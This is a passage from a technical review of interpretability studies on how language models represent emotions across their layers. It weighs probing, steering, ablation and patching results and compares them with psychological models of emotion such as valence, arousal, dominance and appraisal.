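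Keeman pooled the scenes with the texts that contain emotion words and grouped them in two ways, by emotion and by which set they came from.

| Model | Grouped by emotion | Grouped by set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.038 | 0.133 |

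In four models, the presence of emotion words seems to matter more than the emotion itself. Instruction tuning is associated with stronger grouping by emotion in the larger Llama model but weaker grouping in Gemma, so these results show no general effect of tuning.

The comparison puts emotion at a disadvantage, which could partly explain its lower scores. With eight groups, b is the distance to the closest of seven alternatives, while with two groups there is only one alternative. If the other emotions lie at average distances of 9.6 to 11 from a text, only the 9.6 counts. A measure of how much of the total variance each grouping explains, adjusted for the number of groups, would treat them more evenly.

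The sets also differ in authors, topics and probably style, so grouping by set isn't purely grouping by emotion words. Keeman doesn't say whether the distances are straight-line or cosine distances, which matters because the part that all activations share affects only cosine distances.

Keeman then tested whether scenes with the same emotion are alike across topics. For each emotion and model, a permutation test compared how similar that emotion's scenes on different topics were to each other with how similar they were to scenes for other emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.004 in the base Gemma model. Keeman estimates that, with only four scenes per topic, the tests had a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so they don't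 show that topic matters more than emotion.

In a much larger sample, the strongest grouping may be by valence. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied 36,308 comments from GoEmotions, each with exactly one label, in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted the activations into 2 to 35 clusters without using the labels. The silhouette score was highest for two clusters in every model, and these largely separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent. Probes could still recover much of the finer information. These results come from the layers that best match the 28 labels, at 76 to 94 percent of depth, so they don't show whether early layers already separate comments by valence.

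Another weakness of Keeman's sample is that one clinical psychologist wrote every scene and assigned its emotion, and no independent panel has confirmed that readers see the same emotion. More texts by the same author would not fix this. On the larger collection, Keeman also tested a smaller language model trained to recognise seven emotions. It rated the scenes as more emotional than their neutral versions, but it tended to label them "disgust" and picked the intended emotion only 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for texts with emotion words. Keeman sees this as more evidence that models detect emotion without identifying which emotion it is. It could also mean that some scenes don't clearly convey the intended emotion. Even then, the high probe scores show that the author's eight categories differ consistently in something that the larger models represent.

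### The same words in a different context

In a second Tylenol test, Sofroniew and colleagues followed the effect of the dose through Claude's layers.

A user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and no longer have any pain, and asks for help getting more. Two versions of the message differ by one digit, giving the dose as either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which can kill. The early layers show no clear difference at that digit. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" responds more strongly to the dangerous dose, and the difference is largest just before the assistant's reply. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so this difference reflects the danger of the situation, not the mood they express.

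The next test compares a user who says they are feeling an emotion with one who says they are not feeling it. In early layers, the vector for that emotion responds about equally to the emotion word with or without the "not". By the late layers, its response to the negated version drops to nearly zero. Because the "not" comes before the emotion word, attention could have carried it to that word from the start, but in early layers this has little effect on the emotion vector.

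The negation already has some effect in early layers at the word "now", which ends the user's statement. Just before the assistant's reply, the two versions differ only in later layers.

A third prompt changes the context of a sentence but not its wording. A user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either really hard or really good lately, then describes a big anniversary party with close friends and live music in identical words. The early layers differ most at "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the shared sentence about the party. The late layers, however, continue to represent more happiness in the "good" version. That difference peaks at "throwing", the verb that introduces the party, continues at a low level through the sentence, and becomes pronounced just before the reply.

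These tests support the conclusion that early layers mostly represent the local word and later layers its meaning in context. The evidence is limited because the party and overdose examples are each a single prompt.

An early layer may represent context even if its measured response is weak. The researchers look for the effect of context along the emotion vectors, which are averages over many tokens from many stories. In an early layer, these averages probably consist mostly of word meanings. If the layer represented the danger of 8,000 mg in some other direction, it would not show up along the "terrified" vector. A probe trained on safe and dangerous doses at each layer could find such a direction.

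### From detecting emotion to arranging it

Keeman finds that models detect emotional scenes within the first few layers, and Sofroniew and colleagues find that early layers mostly register individual words. Both can be true, because a model may only need to gather the tone of a text's words into the final position to separate emotional scenes from neutral texts. "Urn" and "untouched" each suggest that something is wrong, and a few steps of attention could combine these hints before any layer represents who died.

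If this explanation is right, shuffling the words of each scene should reduce detection only slightly in early layers and more in later ones. Early detection should also fail when a scene differs from its neutral version by only one number, as in the Tylenol prompts. The rage scene about the college fund could test this if little but the balance were changed. If early probes could still tell the two versions apart, early layers would be doing more than collecting the tone of words.

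Even perfect detection of emotional texts would not show whether anger lies next to disgust. Suppose that neutral texts have an activation of zero, and that every emotional text has a value of 1 on a shared coordinate and a value of 1 on a coordinate specific to its emotion. The shared coordinate separates emotional from neutral texts perfectly, but all eight emotions are equally far apart, so anger is no closer to disgust than to any other emotion.

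Subtracting the average over the emotions removes the shared coordinate from each emotion vector. In the example, any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of −1/7, or about −0.14. The early signal that Keeman's detection probe uses is therefore largely separate from the differences between emotions that Wang and colleagues plotted.

The AUROC for the eight emotion probes is an average over all the emotions, so it doesn't show which ones the probes confuse. Iyer and colleagues do report results for particular pairs. In all seven of their models, including the Llama model that Wang and colleagues studied, comments labelled as anger and as disgust fall into the same cluster more often than comments from different emotion families usually do. Fear clusters most often with nervousness, and grief tends to cluster with sadness. These results support the link between anger and disgust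 using natural text and full activations rather than a plot. But the prompt asked each model to identify the emotion, and the clusters come from late layers, so the comments may be close because the model is preparing similar answers.

Keeman's scenes would allow a better test of both pairs, since they depict rage, loathing, grief and terror without using emotion words. The larger collection has 24 scenes for each emotion, spread over six topics. One could compute emotion vectors from these scenes at every layer and check whether loathing is the nearest neighbour of rage, whether terror is the nearest neighbour of grief, and at what depth this begins. The averaged static embeddings of the same scenes would give the baseline. The loathing scenes would need particular care, because Keeman warns that their dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", may be associated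 with disgust in the models' training data.

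## Interventions: whether the early representations affect the output

Probes and clusters show what information a layer contains, but the model may never use it. Suppose that at some layer angry texts have the activation (1, 1) and sad texts (−1, −1), and that the later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe could read the emotion perfectly from the second coordinate, yet changing that coordinate would have no effect on the output. To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

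Researchers test whether early representations affect the output in three main ways. Steering adds a vector to the activations. If the replies change, the later layers respond to that direction, though perhaps only because the added vector is larger than anything in normal use. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting the output of a neuron or a layer to zero. If the model then does worse, it needed that component, but the ablation may also have damaged unrelated abilities. If nothing changes, other components may have done the same job. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The copied values are realistic, but they include everything the first run had computed at that position, not only the emotion.

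### Steering and circuits in Llama

In their steering experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the residual stream h at the last token of the user's message:

h ← h + 8 · RMS(h) · v

Here, v is the vector for the target emotion, with length 1, and RMS(h) is the root mean square of the coordinates of h. In Llama-3.2-3B, h has 3,072 coordinates, so each push is about 14 percent as long as h. The steered layers, 11 to 20, lie between 39 and 71 percent of the way through the model. The overall success rate was 91 percent. It was 68 percent for surprise and above 93 percent for each of the other five emotions.

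They then looked for the components that produce these directions. They measured a neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by how far its output weights point along v. Zeroing the two to four highest-ranked neurons in every layer sharply lowered the model's "emotion score", and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only a little more. A few attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, had a similarly large effect. Randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

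The emotion score is the projection of the residual stream onto the emotion vectors, summed over the layers. Wang and colleagues picked the neurons that contribute most to this projection, so removing them was almost certain to lower the score. The result shows that a few components produce most of the emotion direction, but it doesn't show that the replies become less emotional without them.

The effect is less concentrated in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing the top two anger neurons per layer produces only 12 percent of the drop from zeroing 512. Zeroing one random head per layer lowers the score by 129 points, more than the average drop of 107 for the top-ranked heads. The top-ranked heads have a clearly larger effect than random ones only when about four or more are zeroed per layer.

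The next experiment covers the whole depth of the Llama model. Wang and colleagues pushed the output of one attention or MLP step at a time along its own emotion vector. They measured how far the final activation moved along a reference direction, which they had averaged from layers 21 to 25. The influence of a step is

I = shift along the reference direction / size of the push

If the later layers left the push unchanged, *I* would equal the cosine similarity between the local vector and the reference. A higher value would mean that later layers amplify the push. Scores for individual layers could have shown how much the early layers matter, but Wang and colleagues report only that the ranking of the steps hardly depends on the size of the push.

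They used the scores to assemble a circuit of 560 neurons and heads for each emotion. Every step gets a minimum number of components, and the most influential steps get more. To induce anger without an instruction, for example, they added to each component the difference between its average activation in the angry runs and its average across all six kinds of run. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2,870 of the 2,880 replies (99.65 percent), including all the surprised ones.

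This is strong evidence that the components can control the tone of the text. But the method changes components at all depths at once, so the effect could come entirely from the middle and late layers. Repeating it with only the components in the first quarter of the network would test whether the early ones affect tone on their own.

The circuits for different emotions overlap little in their neurons (0.056 on average) but much more in their attention heads (0.454). If the circuits for anger and disgust overlapped more than other pairs, that would support the grouping, but Wang and colleagues don't report the overlap for individual pairs.

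### Why steering fails in Qwen

The table compares the two models on new event descriptions. The numbers are percentages of replies that matched the target emotion.

| Emotion | Llama, steered | Llama, circuit | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, steered | Qwen, circuit at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100 | 87.3 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100 | 93.5 | 0.0 | 40.6 |
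| Disgust | 93.8 | 100 | 88.3 | 3.7 | 100 |
| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |

Wang and colleagues didn't test their explanation that safety training blocks steering towards the four unpleasant emotions in Qwen, and the rest of the table fits it poorly. Qwen readily writes angry replies when the prompt asks for them, so the training would have to block steering but not instructions. With the circuit method at double strength, disgust rises to 100 percent but anger only to 18 percent. Safety training might suppress anger more than disgust, since hostile replies are a bigger problem for a chatbot, but a general resistance to unpleasant emotions wouldn't predict such a gap.

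The steering may have been too weak. Sun and colleagues had to steer two Qwen3 models about seven times as strongly as Llama 3.1-8B to get comparable changes in behaviour, such as how often the models refuse requests. This is only weak evidence, because those are newer Qwen models and refusing is not the same as sounding angry.

If the steering was too weak for the other emotions, happiness and surprise may have worked at the same strength because an assistant's usual tone is already closer to them. The results by type of event fit this idea, since the intervention seems to work less well when the event suggests a different tone. At double strength, the circuit for sadness succeeds in 32 percent of replies to good news and 96 percent of replies to bad news. For happiness, the rate falls from 100 percent after good news to 60 percent after bad news.

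Steering the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no safety training, would help to test this explanation. If anger steering also failed there at the same strength, safety training could not be the main cause.

### Where patching changes the inferred emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing the early layers, though they studied how models recognise emotion in text rather than how they express it. Ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters read short descriptions of events from crowd-enVENT and chose the writer's emotion from 13 labels. For each model, the researchers kept only the descriptions where its label matched the writer's. They then copied the last-token activations from the model's run on one description into its run on another description with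 a different emotion. They counted a patch as successful if the model then named the first description's emotion.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, patching the residual stream in early layers has no effect. From about layer 10 of 16 (63 percent of depth), it usually changes the answer. Success in the last layers means little, because the final activation at the patched position determines the answer, so a patch there simply transfers the answer.

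Patching only the output of the attention steps works mainly at layers 9 to 11. Zeroing the attention output in these layers lowers the model's accuracy the most, while zeroing it in later layers has almost no effect. Layer 9 is also the first where the last token attends to emotionally important words in the description. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the emotional information in these layers, and they found a similar pattern in the middle layers of the other models. When the task was instead to name the first word of a text, the final layers mattered most.

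Most of these patches covered five consecutive layers, almost a third of the small Llama model, so the boundaries are imprecise. But patches of one or three layers also worked best at layer 10.

The model may still use early emotion representations even though early patches fail. The patch replaces only the last token, and if attention doesn't bring the specific emotion there until layer 9, earlier patches have nothing relevant to copy. The words of the description could already be grouped by emotion at their own positions. Tak and colleagues also tried patching the last five tokens and found no comparable effect at the other four, but the words that convey the emotion often come earlier in the text.

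Keeman used the same model and a similar prompt, and could detect emotional scenes perfectly at the last token by layer 4, so that position holds some emotional information early on. But Tak and colleagues mostly swapped one emotional text for another. If the early signal only marks a text as emotional, the swap would leave it unchanged.

Tak and colleagues also steered the model by adding the direction that a linear probe had learned for an emotion. This too fails in early layers and works much better after layer 9. Steering with directions for how a person evaluates a situation gives sensible results only in the middle layers (about 9 to 11) and has little effect in later ones. They attribute the early failures to later layers overwriting the change. The early directions may also be poor. A probe with one hidden layer predicts emotion from the early layers considerably better than a linear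 one, which suggests that a single direction doesn't capture how those layers represent emotion.

### Emotional salience or a particular emotion

Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into the models' runs on scenes without such words. The two texts had different emotions, such as rage and grief, in 17 pairs and the same emotion in 8. At the best layer in each of three models, patching succeeded for all 17 different-emotion pairs and 7 of the 8 same-emotion pairs. Keeman infers that a patch transfers "an affective salience signal", a general sign that the text is emotionally significant, which would help the model identify the scene's own emotion whatever emotion the source text had. That would support Keeman's view that models detect emotion and categorise it in separate steps.

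Keeman's definition of success suggests instead that the patches transferred a particular emotion, which is the opposite of the salience reading. A patch counts as successful if the model's prediction shifts towards the emotion of the source text, so a success rate of 100 percent means that activations from a rage text shifted the prediction for a grief scene towards rage. Elsewhere in the paper, Keeman describes the same result as an improvement in classifying the target scene, but doesn't give the target's accuracy before and after the patch.

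A simpler explanation for the higher rate with different emotions is that if both texts express grief, for example, the model may already answer "grief", which leaves little room for a shift towards it. The gap also comes from a single pair in each model. If one failure among 25 pairs occurred at random, it would be among the 8 same-emotion pairs 32 percent of the time.

Patching activations from emotional texts into neutral ones would test whether the patch carries the emotion or only salience. If it carries only salience, patches from rage and grief texts should have the same effect on the model's answer about a neutral scene. If it carries the emotion, the answer should match the emotion of the source text.

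Keeman also zeroed whole attention or MLP outputs, one layer at a time, and called a layer critical if accuracy fell by more than 20 percent. The table gives the number of critical layers for texts with emotion words and for scenes without them.

| Model | Layers | Attention, with emotion words | Attention, without | MLP, with emotion words | MLP, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
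| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing attention layer 9 does more damage than zeroing any other attention layer, in line with the results of Tak and colleagues. It lowers accuracy by 52.5 percent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 percent on the scenes. Keeman interprets the table as showing that small models need nearly all their layers to identify an emotion in text without emotion words, while larger models distribute the computation so widely that no single layer is essential.

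These figures include early layers, because if 14 of the 16 MLP outputs are critical, at least two of the first four must be. But zeroing a layer removes everything it contributes, including whatever the model needs to understand the sentence. The scenes are harder to classify even without knockouts, so general damage would probably affect them more. Repeating the knockouts with a question about where each scene takes place would show how much of the loss is specific to emotion.

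The early layers of the larger models may still affect the output even though no single layer is critical, since the remaining layers may compensate for a missing one.

### Changing the early layers alone

None of these experiments shows that an early change by itself alters the emotion a model expresses. Wang and colleagues steered in the middle layers, and their circuits spanned the whole network. Keeman's successful patches between the two sets of texts were made between 56 and 81 percent of the way through the layers. Tak and colleagues intervened early and found no useful effect, but they measured the emotion a model names rather than the tone of its writing.

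Sun and colleagues measured the tone of Llama 3.1-8B's replies to 130 neutral prompts while steering the model along their valence and arousal directions. On a five-point scale, valence rose by up to 0.75 or fell by up to 0.73. Arousal rose by up to 0.50 but fell by only 0.16. These directions therefore affect the text, but the researchers steered every token at every layer, so we can't tell from the results which layers were responsible.

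If steering the middle layers changes a model's replies, that doesn't show that the early grouping matters, because a middle layer can use early information without using the part that makes two emotions neighbours. Suppose the early vectors are (2, 1) for anger, (2, −1) for disgust and (−4, 0) for happiness. The first coordinate makes anger and disgust neighbours, but the second alone distinguishes all three emotions. The middle layers could use only the second coordinate and build their own arrangement from it. Steering those layers would then change the replies even though the early grouping had no effect on them.

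One could test this by removing only what anger and disgust share (the first coordinate in the example) from the early layers. If the arrangement in later layers and the model's replies stayed the same, neither would depend on the early grouping.

Steering only at layers 0 to 8 would be simpler, but any effect on the output would be hard to interpret. A vector added at layer 2 stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the middle layers might use it directly. Subtracting the same vector just before layer 9 would remove this route, so any remaining effect would have to come from what the early layers computed from the vector.

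### Whether errors fall on the neighbouring emotion

If the grouping affects the output, steering for anger should sometimes produce disgust, and steering for sadness should sometimes produce fear. If the vectors for anger and disgust had a cosine similarity of 0.7, moving the activations by 1 along the anger vector would also move them by 0.7 along the disgust vector. But steering for anger wouldn't produce disgust if the output layers respond only to the difference between the two emotions, which they might.

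Checking for spillover between neighbouring emotions would require a confusion table, with a row for each target emotion and a column for each emotion that raters see in the replies. None of these studies includes one for steered or patched outputs. Tak and colleagues include a confusion table, but only for the model's ordinary answers. They mention that some patches in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct changed the answer to an emotion similar to the target instead of the target itself. This is the closest evidence of spillover, but it comes from 200 pairs of texts, and Tak and colleagues don't say which emotions were involved.

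Blind relabelling of the replies in Wang and colleagues' study would give such a table, but their circuit method produced too few failures to show a pattern (nine for anger and one for happiness). The replies from ordinary steering are more promising, since 155 of the 480 meant to sound surprised did not. If most of those 155 sounded happy, that would fit the pairing of joy with surprise in Zhang and Zhong's maps. For anger and disgust, weaker steering would probably work best, because it should produce more replies that don't express the intended emotion.

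## Comparison with the structure of human emotion

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people arrange emotions, and comparing a model with people requires one of them. The accounts largely agree that pleasant emotions lie far from unpleasant ones, but they differ on which unpleasant emotions are close together. The two pairs, anger with disgust and sadness with fear, fall within this area of disagreement because all four emotions are unpleasant.

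### Four accounts of which emotions are close

James Russell's 1980 circumplex model places emotions on a circle, with valence as one axis and arousal as the other. Fear sits beside anger because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is in a different part of the circle because it is lower in arousal.

Dominance can distinguish anger from fear when valence and arousal do not. In a training quiz in *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025), participants decide whether an emotion with a valence of −2.5, an arousal of 2.5 and a dominance of 2, on scales from −5 to 5, is sadness, anger or fear. The answer is anger. The arousal is too high for sadness, and only the dominance rules out fear, because a frightened person seldom feels that much in control.

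Phillip Shaver and colleagues (1987) built a tree of emotion words from how people sorted them by similarity. Anger, sadness and fear are main branches, and disgust is a smaller branch within anger. The tree therefore supports pairing anger with disgust. It supports pairing sadness with fear only if those two branches join each other before either joins anger.

Language models produce similar trees. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave Llama models sentences followed by "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words as the next word. Words from the same category in Shaver's tree tend to fall under the same branch of the model's tree, and the pattern is clearer in larger models. But the comparison is visual and based on the models' outputs, so it isn't evidence about early layers.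 The broad categories can also match even if sadness and fear join at different levels in the two trees.

The fourth account is appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate their situation. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth (1985) studied 15 emotions with questions about, for example, who was responsible, who was in control, and how certain and fair the outcome was. Blame and control suggest pairing anger with disgust and fear with sadness, because people are usually angry at someone and often disgusted by what someone has done, while danger and loss can seem beyond anyone's control.

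Other appraisals separate fear from sadness and disgust from anger. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), which reuses Smith and Ellsworth's questions, gives fear as an example of an emotion with low certainty, whereas sadness often follows a loss that has already happened. It also gives disgust as an example of turning attention away from the cause, whereas anger often turns attention toward it. Appraisal theory therefore predicts the two pairs only if blame and control count for more than certainty and attention.

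The mistakes people make when labeling photographs of faces support pairing disgust with anger, but not fear with sadness. People often mistake disgust for anger, but they tend to confuse fear with surprise.

### The six distances

Human ratings make it possible to calculate what the first two accounts predict. *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (2021) lists these values from Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 ratings, which Sofroniew and colleagues also used:

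| Dimension | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| Arousal | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.82 | −0.27 |
| Dominance | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.43 | −0.33 |

All four have nearly the same valence, so valence cannot determine the pairs. The distance between two emotions is

d = √(Δv² + Δa² + Δd²)

where the three terms are the differences in valence, arousal and dominance. Anger and fear differ by 0.11, 0.23 and 0.68. Their distance is 0.25 on valence and arousal alone, and 0.73 once dominance is included. The table gives all six distances, with a last column that leaves out arousal instead.

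| Pair | Valence and arousal | All three | Valence and dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger–disgust | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Anger–fear | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Anger–sadness | 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| Disgust–fear | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Disgust–sadness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Fear–sadness | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.10 |

Of the four emotions, fear and sadness are the farthest apart in valence and arousal. Fear is closest to anger, then to disgust. If we divide the four into pairs, anger goes with fear and disgust with sadness. The distances within those pairs add up to 0.88, compared with 1.35 for the pairs that Wang and colleagues saw.

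Adding dominance as the third dimension supports pairing anger with disgust, but not fear with sadness. Anger and disgust are then clearly the closest two emotions, while fear and sadness are still the farthest apart. The pairs from Wang and colleagues' plots now have the smallest total distance, at 1.39 against 1.49 for anger with fear and disgust with sadness. But that is only because anger and disgust are so close; fear and sadness are paired because they are the two left over. Squaring the distances before adding them reverses the result.

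Both pairs appear clearly in the last column, which leaves out arousal. Even with arousal included, fear and sadness become each other's nearest neighbours once differences in arousal count for slightly less than half as much as differences in valence and dominance.

This suggests that the pairs arise because models represent pleasantness and control well but arousal poorly, which would place fear close to sadness. Most of the layer-by-layer studies found arousal weaker or harder to locate than valence. Such an arrangement would match people's ratings of control but not their ratings of arousal, which is a much narrower claim than that the model arranges emotions as people do.

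If this explanation is right, any closeness between fear and sadness in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 27B should weaken from layer 27 of 46 onward, because the second component lines up reliably with arousal only from that layer on. Hollowell's released vectors would be enough to check this.

The calculation depends on a single rating per dimension for each emotion, and disgust's position is the least certain. If its dominance were rated below about −0.20 instead of 0.11, disgust would be closer to fear than to anger. A rating that low is plausible, since a person can feel overpowered by something disgusting, and in Gemma 2 27B "disgusted" shares a cluster with "afraid".

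Other collections of ratings use different scales. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a study of emotion in images, rates sadness at −0.90 for valence, −0.42 for arousal and −0.67 for dominance, which makes the lack of control in sadness much more prominent. The ratings for other emotions could also change, so these values can't replace just one column of the table.

Repeating the whole calculation with *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2018), which covers about 20,000 English words, would be a good check. Its annotators saw four words at a time and picked the highest and lowest on a dimension, so they didn't have to give each word a number.

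### Only three ways to form two pairs

Four emotions can be divided into two pairs in only three ways:

- anger with disgust, and fear with sadness
- anger with fear, and disgust with sadness
- anger with sadness, and disgust with fear

An arrangement unrelated to affect that happened to form two pairs would match any given theory a third of the time. Researchers can also easily find a theory that fits after seeing the plot. If four theories each had an independent one-in-three chance of matching, at least one would match about 80 percent of the time. Real theories of emotion overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still too high for a match to mean much.

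The third pair that Zhang and Zhong report, joy with surprise, adds less evidence than it seems to. Joy is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, and surprise is the only other one that isn't clearly unpleasant, so any model that separates pleasant from unpleasant will probably pair them. That leaves the same three ways to pair the other four emotions, out of the 15 ways to pair all six.

Predicting the order of all six distances would be a much harder test of a theory, because six distances can be ordered in 720 ways. A correct prediction made in advance would be some evidence for the theory. Wang and colleagues' plots don't provide distances, so this test requires the activations.

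### Control as an axis in models

Low control is the most plausible link between fear and sadness, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) report an axis resembling control in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They used a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, averaged each sentence's activations in Llama 3.1-8B, and calculated the principal components at each layer.

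The first component looks like valence, with happiness, excitement and surprise at one end and anger and fear at the other. The second has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other. Reichman and colleagues interpret it as dominance or perceived control, which fits the pairing of fear with sadness.

But the same contrast could reflect valence again, since fear and sadness are unpleasant and happiness is not. Anger would distinguish between the two readings, because it is unpleasant but high in control. If the second component represents control, anger should be nearer to happiness than to sadness on it. Reichman and colleagues don't mention anger in their description of the component.

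Their third component has happiness, excitement and envy at one end and anger and fear at the other, and they interpret these ends as approach and avoidance. This label fits poorly, because psychologists usually count anger as an approach emotion, since angry people tend to confront the cause. With only nine categories, one of them neutral, it is easy to find a plausible name for almost any order. Because the first and third components both put anger with fear, these axes together don't clearly support the two pairs.

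Control is hard to separate from valence in general. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) represents the meanings of the 27 GoEmotions categories as vectors and measures how closely each vector aligns with axes for valence, arousal and dominance (control). Across the categories, dominance rises by 0.91 for each increase of 1 in valence. Love and joy score high on dominance, and nervousness and fear score low, largely because of how pleasant or unpleasant they are.

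With all three coordinates, anger and fear are only 0.10 apart in this space, and fear and sadness are 0.51 apart, the most of any two among the four. The picture changes when one looks at dominance alone and subtracts the part that valence predicts:

D′ = D − (0.91V − 0.002)

Anger (+0.06) and disgust (+0.04) are then positive, and fear (−0.04) and sadness (−0.12) are negative, as in the two pairs. The differences are small, though, and fear is as far from disgust as from sadness. Applying the same subtraction to the second component in Llama would show whether that component is related to control apart from valence.

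Reichman and colleagues find that the order of the emotions along the components changes little from layer to layer. Between layers, the average rank correlation is 0.87 for the first component, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third. This suggests that much of the order is present early on, although a few early layers could differ without lowering the average much. Some of the early order could also come from the static embeddings included in each sentence's average.

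The components also carry over to human-written text. Using eight datasets in five languages, including German plays and Hindi short stories, Reichman and colleagues compared each emotion's average activation with its counterpart in the synthetic data. The average cosine similarities range from 0.83 to 0.94 and are hardly lower for the other languages than for English.

Relative distances between the emotions are less stable. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers severely stretch or compress them. Reichman and colleagues therefore make their claim about the directions of the emotions but not the exact distances between them. The claim about anger and disgust concerns distance, so this kind of agreement across datasets doesn't confirm it.

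Reichman and colleagues also counted the neurons that respond selectively to an emotion. In Llama 3.1-8B, an average of 75 percent of the neurons in a layer distinguish one of the six basic emotions from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9, and the share is already 76 percent in the first layer. They compare this with constructionist theories, in which emotions arise from general-purpose processes spread across the brain rather than from a separate region for each. The analogy is loose because they scored each neuron by its highest activation anywhere in the text, so a single word that signals the emotion would be enough for a neuron to count as selective. The high share in the first layer suggests that the rewritten sentences contain many such words.

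### Blame and other appraisals in the layers

Tak and colleagues tested appraisal theory inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The people who wrote the crowd-enVENT descriptions also rated the events, for example on how pleasant they were and how far the writer or someone else caused them. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each rating, alongside the probe that identifies the emotion. They calculated the cosine similarity between the weights for each appraisal and those for each emotion. If anger involves blaming others, its weights should point in a similar direction to those for "someone else caused this".

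The similarities have the expected signs at every layer. They are largest in the early layers, start to fall around layer 10 of 16, and are close to zero in the last layer. Tak and colleagues suggest that the early layers organise emotions by appraisal and that later layers separate emotion from appraisal as they specialise.

This would be the best evidence for an early arrangement that follows a psychological theory, but Tak and colleagues also report that a linear probe can't detect the appraisals in the earlier layers. The weights of a probe that predicts badly can still resemble those of another probe if both rely on the same crude signal. Words like "stolen" or "crying" could push the probes for anger and unpleasantness in a similar direction without the layer representing who was to blame. In the last layer, the appraisal probes work well, so a similarity near zero there means that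 emotions and appraisals lie along different directions, not that the appraisals have disappeared.

Their interventions at layer 9 give firmer support. They removed from each appraisal's direction everything that the other appraisals' directions could reproduce, so that pushing the model towards "someone else caused this" would not also push it towards "this was unpleasant". Pushing the model towards blaming others made it answer "anger" more often, and pushing it away from blaming others made it answer "guilt" more often. Increasing pleasantness led to joy and pride, while decreasing it led to sadness, guilt and anger. Pushing towards an unpleasant event that someone else had caused also increased anger.

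These results show that the model uses something like blame to choose an emotion in the middle of the network. If shared blame is what brings disgust close to anger, increasing blame on others should also lead to more answers of "disgust", and fewer of "sadness" and "fear". Tak and colleagues single out only anger. The same intervention on control would test the pairing of fear and sadness, since less control should increase both.

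### Early features and ratings from two languages

Human ratings also predict some of what happens in fairly early layers. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied layer 9 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 7 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, a little over a fifth of the way through each model. Both models were instruction-tuned. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning.

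Researchers collected English and Chinese words that people associate with the names of 26 emotions and noted which features these words activate. They then compressed the features into a three-dimensional map. All three dimensions correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal. However, the mapping method had access to the emotion labels, so it could have placed words for the same emotion closer together. Since those words usually have similar ratings, this could explain some of the correlation.

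Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the features each word activates. Features in the emotion vocabularies of both languages predict the ratings about as well as the full set of features does, and better than features outside both vocabularies. Valence is easier to predict than arousal, as in most of the other studies. The results combine layers at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the network's depth, so they don't show how the predictions change with depth.

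The models processed single words here, so the features show which connotations a model encodes for a word, but not how it processes a situation. Wu and colleagues also didn't test dominance, and without it their results can't explain why fear would be next to sadness.

Wu and colleagues also steered the model at this early layer, a fifth of the way through, earlier than the interventions in other studies. They took the most distinctive features for an emotion (45 for fear in Gemma) and added the corresponding vector while the model wrote a sentence about a neutral word. As they increased the strength, the sentences scored steadily higher for the intended emotion on a separate classifier. Changing activations this early can therefore alter the emotion a model expresses. As with any early steering, though, the middle layers may be responding to the added vector directly.

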